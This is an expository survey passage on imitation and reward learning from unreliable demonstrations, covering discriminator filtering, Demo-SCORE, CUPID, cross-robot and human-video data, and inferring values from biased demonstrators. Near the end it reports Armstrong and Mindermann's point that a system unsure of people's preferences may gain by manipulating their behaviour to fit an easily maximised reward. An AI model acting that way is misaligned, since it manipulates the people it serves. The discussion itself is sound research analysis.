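Engineers would want the second discriminator, but training favours the third, because it rejects the most untrusted trips. This discriminator makes no statistical error, since daylight does distinguish the trusted trips from half of the others. Collecting a thousand more trusted trips by day would only strengthen the pattern. The car would learn nothing about driving at night, and a daytime test would not reveal the problem. The correction in DWBC's loss doesn't help, because it assumes that the relevant untrusted trips look like the trusted ones. The theorems on semi-verified learning avoid the problem by assuming that the trusted points come from the same source as all the relevant data.

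The first discriminator is worse still, because it discards half the data without raising the relevant share. A network could end up close to it if brightness is easy to detect in the camera images and the route is not. With few trusted examples, the network could also learn to recognise a particular car's bonnet or one afternoon's weather. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* notes that discriminator-based methods overfit easily, and creates artificial data partly for this reason. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds that a discriminator tends to develop a biased decision boundary when the untrusted data vastly outnumbers the expert data, and proposes a regularisation term to counter this.

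A set of known bad examples can remove part of the error. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adapts DWBC to train one discriminator on good examples and another on bad ones, then subtracts the second rating from the first. If the bad examples also come from daytime trips, daylight raises both ratings, and the subtraction cancels its effect. But if both discriminators rate every night trip near zero, the difference is also near zero, and the relevant night trips still score no higher than the others.

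ILID would recover a little of the night driving. If a trip started before dawn and reached the coast road in daylight, ILID would use the last K actions before the first state that resembled the trusted examples. It would not use the rest of the night driving.

Confidence scores have an advantage here because Wu and colleagues draw the scored examples at random from the data itself. A random fifth of the 100 trips would include only about two relevant night trips. If only one trip in a hundred took place at night, the sample would probably contain none. Engineers can deliberately choose night trips to score, but only if they already know that lighting matters.

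### Selecting data by its effect on performance

Outside information can also come from watching the trained policy act. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) reweights each demonstration during training using a separate measure of the imitator's performance. More recent methods need only a record of which test runs succeeded.

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) starts with demonstrations that all succeeded. Some show strategies that people can carry out but robots can't, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. The paper's method, Demo-SCORE, trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it at several stages of training. It then trains small classifiers to distinguish states in successful runs from states in failed ones, and picks the classifier that does best on runs from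 the last stage, which were held out from their training. Finally, it discards every demonstration whose average predicted chance of success is below the average for the runs that the classifier learned from, so the amount removed depends on the data.

Demo-SCORE can choose which demonstrations to remove using fewer than 100 test runs. Policies trained on the remaining demonstrations succeeded 15–35 percentage points more often than policies trained on all of them. They also failed little more than half as often as policies from earlier methods that use the test runs differently, for example by adding the successful ones to the training data.

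*CUPID* traces results back to individual demonstrations. It uses *influence functions*, which estimate from a single trained policy how its behaviour would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. The score of a demonstration is the average over all test runs of

outcome × (how much the demonstration raises the probability of the actions in that run),

where the outcome is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration thus loses points if it encouraged the actions in a failed run and gains points if it discouraged them. Engineers decide how many of the lowest-scoring demonstrations to remove.

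In one experiment, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place and one third lifted it. The researchers then redistributed the weight in the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. A policy trained on the demonstrations that *CUPID* selected succeeded 84–88% of the time, about the same as one trained on demonstrations selected using the true labels.

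This is a small version of the hard case, in which a filter based on agreement would have kept the wrong demonstrations. The failed runs contained no good behaviour to copy, but they were enough to identify which demonstrations to drop. Demo-SCORE could not run here because it needs some successes to compare with the failures.

In another experiment, similar to the daylight example, a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal movement appeared more often in front of a white background. The policy learned this association and succeeded in 44% of tests, all of which had a white background. *CUPID* identified the horizontal demonstrations with a white background as the cause. Removing low-scoring demonstrations (half of the data in the version the paper illustrates) raised the success rate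 to 84%. Demo-SCORE instead attributed the failures to the stacked book, because it appeared in the failed runs. Each rate comes from 25 runs, so the 40-point gain is uncertain by about 24 points either way.

Removing data doesn't always help. Three simulated tasks used demonstrations from people of mixed skill. One needed only about 15% of its data for the best result, but on another, almost any removal made the policy worse. *CUPID* scores each demonstration separately, so its scores may not show that two demonstrations are useful only together. On a large dataset, computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy.

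Test runs can be as narrow as trusted recordings. If engineers test the slow car only by day, night trips will have little effect on the outcomes and will score near zero. The method may then remove them before it removes daytime trips that help even slightly. In the bin experiment, *CUPID* could correct for the changed weight because the researchers tested the robot with the changed bin. If they had tested only the original bin, the scores would not have favored lifting.

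### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

Trusted answers are most useful where the demonstrations provide the least information. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot identify these gaps and ask about them. Someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the mug upright and away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it comes to a person. A standard learner would infer that the distance to people hardly matters, and would use its first questions to correct that mistake.

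The robot starts with a list of features that might matter. It flags as *underspecified* those whose variation in the demonstrations suggests that the teacher neglected them, and a language model picks out those that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then edits its estimate of how much each feature matters:

- For well-taught features, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For underspecified features, it discards the estimate and treats every value as equally plausible.
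- For irrelevant features, it assumes a value near zero.

The robot then shows the person two movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair for which an answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, the two movements tend to differ in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

In simulations with ten demonstrations, the edited estimate improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with standard questioning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each task. Both the edited estimate and the explanations improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. In this study, the researchers told the robot which features were underspecified,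 so the results show that the method helps when those features are correctly identified.

In the simulations, a robot that wrongly flags a well-taught feature as underspecified discards good information and does worse until enough answers have replaced it. Explanations can also direct attention too narrowly. When only one feature was underspecified, the simulated results improved for the first few questions and then declined, because the answers showed how to treat that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

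This method could have people compare a car's night trip at 40 km/h with one at 60 km/h, and a few answers might fill a gap that thousands of daytime recordings would leave open. But it would never generate questions about visibility if the engineers left visibility off the list of features. If the language model classed visibility as irrelevant, the method would start from the assumption that it doesn't matter and would be unlikely to generate questions about it.

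## When is it better to use irrelevant demonstrations than to discard them?

Irrelevant demonstrations are worth using when they share something with the learner's task and the learner can take that part without copying the rest. Drivers of fast cars can reveal a goal that slow drivers share, failed attempts can show what to avoid, and videos of human hands can show a robot which egg goes in which carton. Such demonstrations can do harm if the learner copies everything in them or if most of the demonstrators make the same mistake. They may also not help if the learner has too little data of its own to connect them to.

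### How experts in different circumstances reveal a goal

One expert's behaviour fits many reward functions, however long we watch. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that a second expert can remove this ambiguity if both have the same reward function but face different dynamics. The paper assumes that the experts maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, so their choices follow a Boltzmann distribution.

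In an invented example, a driver is either at the depot or at the harbour. Every hour, she chooses to stay or to drive to the other place, and a reward loses half its value for each hour she has to wait for it. Her van always starts. She chooses the harbour 88% of the time, whether that means driving there or staying there. Two reward functions explain this equally well. She could be earning 4 points for every hour that begins at the harbour, or 2 points each time she chooses the harbour, even if she doesn't get there.

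A second driver has the same reward function as the first, but his van starts on only one attempt in ten. If he values being at the harbour, his decisions affect his reward less than the first driver's do, because they rarely change where he is.

| Reward function | Chooses the harbour, reliable van | Chooses the harbour, unreliable van |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points for being there | 88% | 59% |
| 2 points for deciding to go or stay there | 88% | 88% |

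The second driver's behaviour therefore shows which explanation is right. A filter that kept only drivers with reliable vans would have removed the evidence.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for when two experts are enough. Each expert's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, the long-run value of being there. With n states and two experts, there are 2n unknowns. Both experts must imply the same reward for each action in each state, which gives equations that link the unknowns. For each action a, these equations have the coefficients

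[ I − γ₁T₁(a) | I − γ₂T₂(a) ],

where I is the identity matrix, T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the two experts' transition probabilities, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their discount factors. The learner can recover the reward function, up to an added constant, exactly when the stacked equations for all actions have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of them are independent. For the two vans, n is 2 and the rank is 3, as required. With two reliable vans, it would be only 2.

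The circumstances need not differ much. In one experiment, agents moved around a grid of 100 squares and slipped at random 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. That difference was enough to recover the reward. Two experts in the same grid were also enough if one was more patient than the other.

No number of experts is enough to identify the whole reward function if the state includes something that nobody can influence, such as the weather. A driver who loves sunshine and one who doesn't care about it can behave identically. But a learner may not need the whole reward function. In a grid with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns left the reward ambiguous, but the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new pattern.

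The learner must know, or estimate, how each expert's actions change the state. It must also know that the experts share a goal. The airport drivers do not, so they would mislead it. Rolland and colleagues also acknowledge that real people do not behave as the idealised model assumes.

### Learning from failures

Failed demonstrations can help in a similar way. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose average features match those of the demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes an extension by Shiarlis and colleagues that also favours policies whose features differ from those of failed demonstrations. Their algorithm focuses first on matching the successes, then on moving away from the failures.

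Suppose successful drivers at the harbour stay two metres from the edge of the quay, and the drivers who end up in the water had come within 20 centimetres of it. All of them passed the same lighthouse. The learner has a reason to give weight to the distance from the edge, because it separates the two groups, but no such reason to give weight to the lighthouse.

The method needs to know which demonstrations failed. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) adds that the reward must be a weighted sum of known features. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version with a neural network, which still requires successful demonstrations and the transition probabilities. A 2011 method learns from failures alone, but someone must sort them by hand into attempts that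 overshoot the goal and attempts that fall short.

These labels require much the same knowledge as a filter, since an engineer who can mark the airport trips as failures could also delete them. Marking them uses more of the information, because the car can then learn to avoid the airport exit. But a wrong label can do more damage than a wrong deletion. If a skilled driver's trip is marked as a failure because a tyre burst, the method treats good driving as something to avoid.

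*Learning from Failures* (2025) also applies the idea to language models. It explicitly includes failures when reconstructing the reward function behind a model trained on human feedback, and claims that this makes the reconstructions sharper and more stable.

### When data from other robots helps

Engineers who train large robot models often pool data from many kinds of robot instead of discarding data from unfamiliar ones. An early example is Open X-Embodiment, a shared dataset from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), RT-1-X, a model trained on the pooled data, beat the original method in four of five settings where the robot had little data of its own. Where the robot had plenty, RT-1-X did not beat RT-1, which was trained for that robot alone.

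This suggests that other robots' data matters most when a robot's own data is scarce. In *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that such data can also fail to help when performance is very weak. They upgraded the cameras and grippers of a wheeled humanoid robot and tested whether demonstrations from the old version still helped. The table shows success rates, each measured over 60 trials.

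| Task and new demonstrations | New data only | New and old data |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a flower in a vase, 4.3 hours | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Putting a flower in a vase, 15.6 hours of better quality | 23.3% | 86.7% |
| Inserting a pen, 18.6 hours | 56.7% | 65.0% |
| Inserting a pen, 13.6 hours of better quality | 71.7% | 98.3% |
| Inserting a pen, with further data | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that old data doesn't help until the robot reaches a certain success rate, then helps a great deal, then helps less as the robot approaches perfection. They suggest that a robot must learn to distinguish the stages of a task, such as approaching, grasping and inserting, before it can connect an old recording of one stage with the same stage on the new hardware.

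The table only partly supports this. The flower results changed when the new demonstrations became both more numerous and better, so the robot's success rate may not explain the change. Success on the pen task started at 56.7%, in the middle of the range where Wang and colleagues expect gains of at least 15 points, but rose only 8.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Still, their rule was useful on a separate watering task, where collecting new demonstrations only until the threshold and then adding the old ones cut collection time from eight hours to 1.5.

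### What robots can learn from human video

Human hands differ from robot grippers more than grippers differ from each other. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) still added three to five hours of human video per task to the training data for a robot's vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Each task included a new element, such as an unfamiliar home, that only the humans had demonstrated.

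| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task shows how the two sources can complement each other. The robot data taught the model to put eggs into cartons, but not to sort them. The model learned the sorting rule from the human videos, and learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

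These gains depended on the model's earlier training. Human video brought no benefit when that training covered none or only a quarter of the available variety of robot scenes and tasks. On the dresser task, there was still no gain at half the variety, and the videos may have made the robot worse. With the full variety, the gains were large, and they were larger still when the earlier training included other kinds of robot.

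*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured which parts of a movement carry over from human video to robots by keeping the robot data fixed and increasing the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. For two kinds of model, the error in predicting where a real robot's wrist would move fell by about a fifth. Predictions of wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently improve. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so each gain is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

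The variety of the videos seemed to matter more than their quantity. When the researchers replaced a mix of sources with a single source of similar size, the error in wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. They note that this comparison also changed the robot supervision, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

If only the coarse part of a human movement suits a robot, a learner can try to use just that part. *X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The first steps, when there is still a lot of noise, determine the rough path, and the last ones determine the details.

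Pace and colleagues add noise to human and robot actions and train a classifier to tell them apart. They train the robot on a human action only at noise levels where the classifier gives it at least a 50% chance of coming from a robot. If a person grasps a pan from above, as the robot can, they use the action at nearly every noise level. If the person grasps it from the side in a way the robot can't copy, the action influences only the rough path.

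The researchers tested this on five tasks with a real arm. Each task had five robot demonstrations and 100 human ones, so α was just under 5% if only the robot's own demonstrations count as relevant. Pooling the data improved little on training with the five robot demonstrations alone, and one pooled method did worse. *X-Diffusion* raised average success rates by 16% over pooling and over filtering by hand, although each method had only ten trials per task. With so few robot demonstrations, its classifier may reject the details of a movement that the robot could make but never demonstrated.

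### Telling the model where each example came from

Another option is to keep all the data and label each demonstration with its source or quality. Engineers then train the model on the demonstrations together with their labels. When they use the model, they give it the label for the kind of behavior they want.

In the harbour example, a policy trained without labels mostly takes the motorway. If each trip is labelled with the type of car and the destination, the policy can learn separate probabilities for each combination. With the labels set to a slow car and the harbour, it takes the coast road 65% of the time and the motorway 10%, just as the novices did. It can still learn to keep its lane and stop at lights from all 100 trips, whereas a policy trained only on the novices' trips would have just 20 to learn from.

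Labels are less reliable for combinations that never occur in the data. Engineers want to ask the model for a skilled driver in a slow car, but every skilled driver in the data had a fast one. The model might combine the two labels sensibly and take the coast road more often, or it might have learned that skilled drivers take the motorway.

A learner may fail to separate its sources even when each one is described correctly. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to control 16 simulated robots, nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. The policy received a description of each body, including its size, mass and limb lengths. The recordings also came with rewards, so the learner had information about quality as well as source.

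With expert recordings, sharing a policy across robots made almost no difference to the average score, which was 63.30 with separate policies and 63.35 with a shared one. When 70% of the recordings came from poorly trained robots, sharing lowered the average slightly, from 39.42 to 37.57, but the effect varied widely between robots. The four-legged Unitree Go2's score rose from 13.76 to 52.39, while the two-legged Unitree G1's fell from 78.93 to 0.86.

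Abe and colleagues trace the losses to conflicting updates. All the robots share one network, so a change that improves one can make another worse, and most of the data came from four-legged robots. Grouping robots with similar bodies and updating the policy one group at a time improved results by up to 39.8%. In a separate test, the researchers trained a policy on 15 robots and then adapted it to the one left out. The G1 learned faster this way than from scratch, so other robots' data can be a useful starting point even for a robot that does badly when it shares a policy with them.

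### How an imitator can outperform its demonstrators

An imitator can outperform all the unreliable demonstrators it learns from if they make different errors. Suppose 100 drivers reach a roundabout with one correct exit and six wrong ones. Each driver has a 40% chance of taking the correct exit and a 10% chance of taking each wrong one. An imitator that copies these probabilities is right 40% of the time, while one that always takes the most common exit is right every time. But if all the mistaken drivers take the same wrong exit, that exit gets 60% of the choices, and the second imitator is always wrong.

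A generative model's *temperature* setting moves it between these two kinds of imitation. At temperature 1, the model draws its next action with the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always takes the most likely action. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if all the demonstrators face the same situations equally often, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, the imitator in effect takes a vote among the demonstrators and can beat every one of them.

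Zhang and colleagues tested this by training each model on records of chess games by players up to a certain rating, without giving it the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

The researchers attribute this to how much the players' moves varied. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, the moves varied less as the rating limit rose, so there were fewer differing mistakes for a vote to cancel out. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. A low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions, probably those where weaker players blunder in different ways.

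These players were unreliable but relevant, because they were all trying to win at chess. If most of the games had come from a variant in which players try to lose their pieces, a low temperature would have favoured giving pieces away.

Voting can produce the right answer even when most votes are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on texts by simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. With 100 experts whose errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the correct answer, while the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong ones. Ten relevant demonstrators can outweigh 90 irrelevant ones in the same way if the irrelevant ones are scattered.

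Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also studied a second mechanism, in which people write mostly about what they know. Suppose 90 people share a false belief about the law and each mention it once, while ten lawyers each state the correct rule ten times. The correct rule then appears 100 times and the false one 90 times, so the model learns the correct one, even though 90% of the people are wrong. If the 90 people each mentioned their belief twice, the model would learn the false rule instead. In the experiments, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts who each knew 10%, or even 1%, of the facts, provided they rarely wrote about anything else.

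The model could also combine facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could. It got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Zhang and colleagues caution that their chess result shows only that a model can remove errors, which is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond human experts.

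### What separates helpful from harmful data

Irrelevant demonstrations are better used than discarded when they have something in common with the task and the learning method can isolate what they share. The unrelated swimmers in the tests by Cao and colleagues shared the goal of swimming forward, but the learner had to match their movements and so could not isolate that goal. A learner that inferred the shared reward might have benefited from them. The table applies both conditions to the slow car.

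| Irrelevant trips | What the slow car could learn | What it needs for this |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cars to the harbour | That drivers want to save time | Knowledge of how fast those cars can go |
| Skilled drivers to the airport | How to handle traffic | Labels for the destination, and enough trips of its own |
| Trips that ended in accidents | What to avoid | Labels for failures, and successful trips to compare |

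Without the information in the last column, discarding the trips is safer. Even with it, engineers can't reliably predict whether the extra data will help. According to *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026), a central gap in the field is the lack of a principled account of which data from other robots is useful. Engineers can train with and without the extra data and compare the results on the target task. Comparing the results for each robot separately matters because an average can hide a failure as severe as the Unitree G1's.

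## Can a learner separate what people value from the mistakes they make?

A learner can separate what people value from their mistakes only if it assumes something about their goals or their reasoning that their behaviour can't confirm. Without such an assumption, the same behaviour fits someone who pursues a goal well, someone who wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible, and someone who wants nothing at all. With suitable assumptions, learners have recovered useful reward functions from biased demonstrators in simulations. A robot can detect that none of the goals it is considering explains a person's behaviour, but it can't determine why.

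### One driver, four explanations

In an invented example, Maya drives a fast car to the harbour. The trip takes 30 minutes by motorway, 40 by the coast road and 50 through the centre. She always takes the coast road, and when roadworks close it, she goes through the centre. A learner that knows this can predict her perfectly in both situations, but it can't tell which of these explanations is right:

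| What Maya wants | How she chooses | Where a self-driving car should take her |
|---|---|---|
| To arrive quickly | Sensibly, but she wrongly believes that jams make the motorway take an hour | By motorway |
| The coast road, or the centre if the coast road is closed | She picks what she values most | By the roads she takes now |
| Anything except those choices | She picks what she values least | By motorway |
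| Nothing | By habit | By any road |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into a policy. A pair fits if p(R) is the policy that the person follows. The paper proves that every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can output that policy whatever the reward function is. A person's behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

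The last three rows are versions of what the paper calls degenerate pairs. In the second row, R gives 1 point to whatever Maya does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the highest-scoring action. In the third row, the reward is −R and the planner picks the lowest-scoring one, so the two minus signs cancel, as they did for raters with negative trust. In the last row, the reward is always zero.

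Watching Maya in more situations doesn't help. Suppose we show her a live map of an empty motorway and she takes it. This could mean that she wanted to arrive quickly all along, but the second explanation also fits if R gives a point for taking the motorway whenever the map shows that it is empty. Rolland and colleagues could identify a reward by comparing experts in different circumstances only because they assumed they knew how the experts planned.

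Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever policy the learner adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss. The learner can't rule out that reward function, because behaviour excludes none.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. A program for any pair that fits can also generate the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn that behaviour into a degenerate pair, for example by giving 1 point to whatever the person does. If the shortest program for any fitting pair takes 10,000 bits and the extra lines take 50, the degenerate pair needs at most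 10,050. Reversing the correct pair requires adding little more than two minus signs to its program.

The correct pair is probably much longer, because it must specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The correct pair must include answers to such questions, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. If this makes the correct pair 11,000 bits long, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, the degenerate pair's prior probability is about 2⁹⁵⁰ times that of the correct one.

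This last step is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program, but they would need to know the correct pair first.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has at least one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could then spread the complexity over both halves by treating Maya as indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the others.

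### Replies, and the assumptions that would help

When two scientific theories make exactly the same predictions, scientists can use either one. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of general relativity and such a rival. The choice between explanations of a person's behavior matters even when their predictions match, because a machine acts on the preferences it infers. All four explanations predict Maya's driving equally well, but her self-driving car would take different roads depending on which one it used.

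People infer each other's intentions every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals are likely.

Another reply is to look at how a person decides as well as what they do. In the paper's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, we could examine her code to see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. For a human Alice, we would first have to know which brain processes represent the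 cards, Bob's confidence and her estimate of her chance of winning.

The assumptions a learner needs depend on which explanations it must exclude. If it assumes that Maya is nearly rational, it can reject the third and fourth explanations, but it then favours the second, which treats her mistake as a taste. If it instead assumes that she wants to arrive as soon as possible, her choices show that she overestimates how long the motorway takes. The learner could use this to interpret her other trips if she makes the same mistake there. But if Maya loves the sea view, the learner will wrongly conclude that she has misjudged the time, and her driving can't reveal the learner's error.

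Assuming that people are rational is especially risky when a machine can influence them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then infers from their purchases that they like the products. They also show that a system unsure of what people want may gain, by its own estimate, from changing people's behaviour so that it fits a reward that is easy to maximise.

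### Learning biases and rewards together

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random error can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead the learner. If it attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasure, it might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

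The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the reversed pair, so they tried two additional assumptions:

- *The learner knows what the person wants in some tasks.* It trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning in those tasks, then uses the network to infer the rewards in other tasks.
- *The person is close to optimal.* The learner first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person.

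The tests used simulated demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. In the first group of six, one demonstrator was optimal, one gave in to nearby temptations, one took long detours to avoid temptation, one planned only a few steps ahead, and two were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The second group of six had the same traits but also made random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over each group.

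| Learner | No random errors | Random errors | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then adjusts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that starts with no assumption about rationality | 3% | 3% | 3% |
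| Exact planner that assumes an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed model with the same kind of network. The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The rewards inferred by the network in that row were almost useless, but with an optimal demonstrator it correctly predicted 72% of actions after the walls of the grid had moved, compared with 64% for the network that started near optimal.

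Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network as a planner. The table supports this only for demonstrators who made no random errors. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners earned 86–89%. When demonstrators made random errors, the exact planner did far worse than the learned planners because it didn't allow for those errors.

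The grids may also have made bias look less harmful than it is. The researchers suggest that a learner can do well by assuming the demonstrator acts optimally, as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because the learner then only has to go there and stay. That assumption wouldn't help with Maya, who always reaches the harbour but takes a slower road than necessary.

Rohin Shah, the lead author, had become less optimistic about the broader aim by the time the paper came out. He doubted that anyone would need to infer all human values perfectly and then optimise them as far as possible. He preferred systems that start with an adequate understanding of people's preferences and keep learning while they act. He also expected that giving the learner more information would work better in practice than learning biases from behaviour alone.

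### How much a wrong model of people costs

No model of people will be exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that both can happen.

Hong and colleagues measure the model's error with the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability and grows as its predictions get worse. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small divergence can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. For example, the demonstrator might be unusually likely to steer at −1.037 but not at −1.036. They consider this unlikely in practice.

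Their positive result requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, the data must fit clearly worse as the learner moves away from the best estimate. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

In an invented example with two roads, the coast road is worth 1 unit more than the centre road. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts that a driver will choose the coast road 73% of the time, but a biased driver chooses it 80% of the time. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.013. With unlimited data, the learner infers a gap in value of 1.39, an error of 0.39. If it knows that the gap lies between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the theorem limits the error to 0.49. If the gap could be anywhere between −5 and 5, the limit rises to about 2. The wider range weakens the guarantee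 because it includes gaps so large that a driver would almost always take the same road, which reveals little about how much better they think it is.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases. If people misjudge how their actions change the state, or care too little about the future, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the bias. But the constants can be large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit for the first bias is 1,000 times the error in people's beliefs about how their actions change the state.

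In the experiments, small errors in the model of the player led to small errors in the inferred reward. One experiment used data from ten people who played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned this behaviour and gave the learner a series of player models, each a mixture of near-optimal play and the cloned behaviour. The more cloned behaviour the model included, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

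This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The reward had only one unknown, the pad's position, and every change to the model moved it directly towards the truth. Researchers who add one bias to a model of real people can't be sure they are moving it towards the truth.

The theorem also assumes that a single reward function fits best under the true model of the person, so it doesn't solve the problem of choosing between Maya's four explanations. And an accurate reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since some environments magnify small errors. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could cause catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

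### Demonstrators who are still learning

A mistake can even be informative if the learner understands its cause. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the two nearby rewards are worth, while an optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward. A learner that knows the person is optimistic can therefore tell which reward they prefer.

Giles and Chan (2020) found a similar effect in people who are still learning a task (*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*). In their simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped. A newcomer's first press reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer, because they don't yet know what the buttons do, but the second press is more informative. If a fruit they like is worth 1, a fruit they dislike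 is worth −1, and β is 1, they press the same button again 73% of the time after getting a fruit they like and 27% of the time after getting one they dislike.

These figures stay the same however often the results are swapped. An experienced person's choice reveals less about their preference as swaps become more common, and reveals nothing if each button gives either fruit half the time, because the choice no longer affects which fruit they get. Even then, the newcomer's reaction still shows which fruit they prefer.

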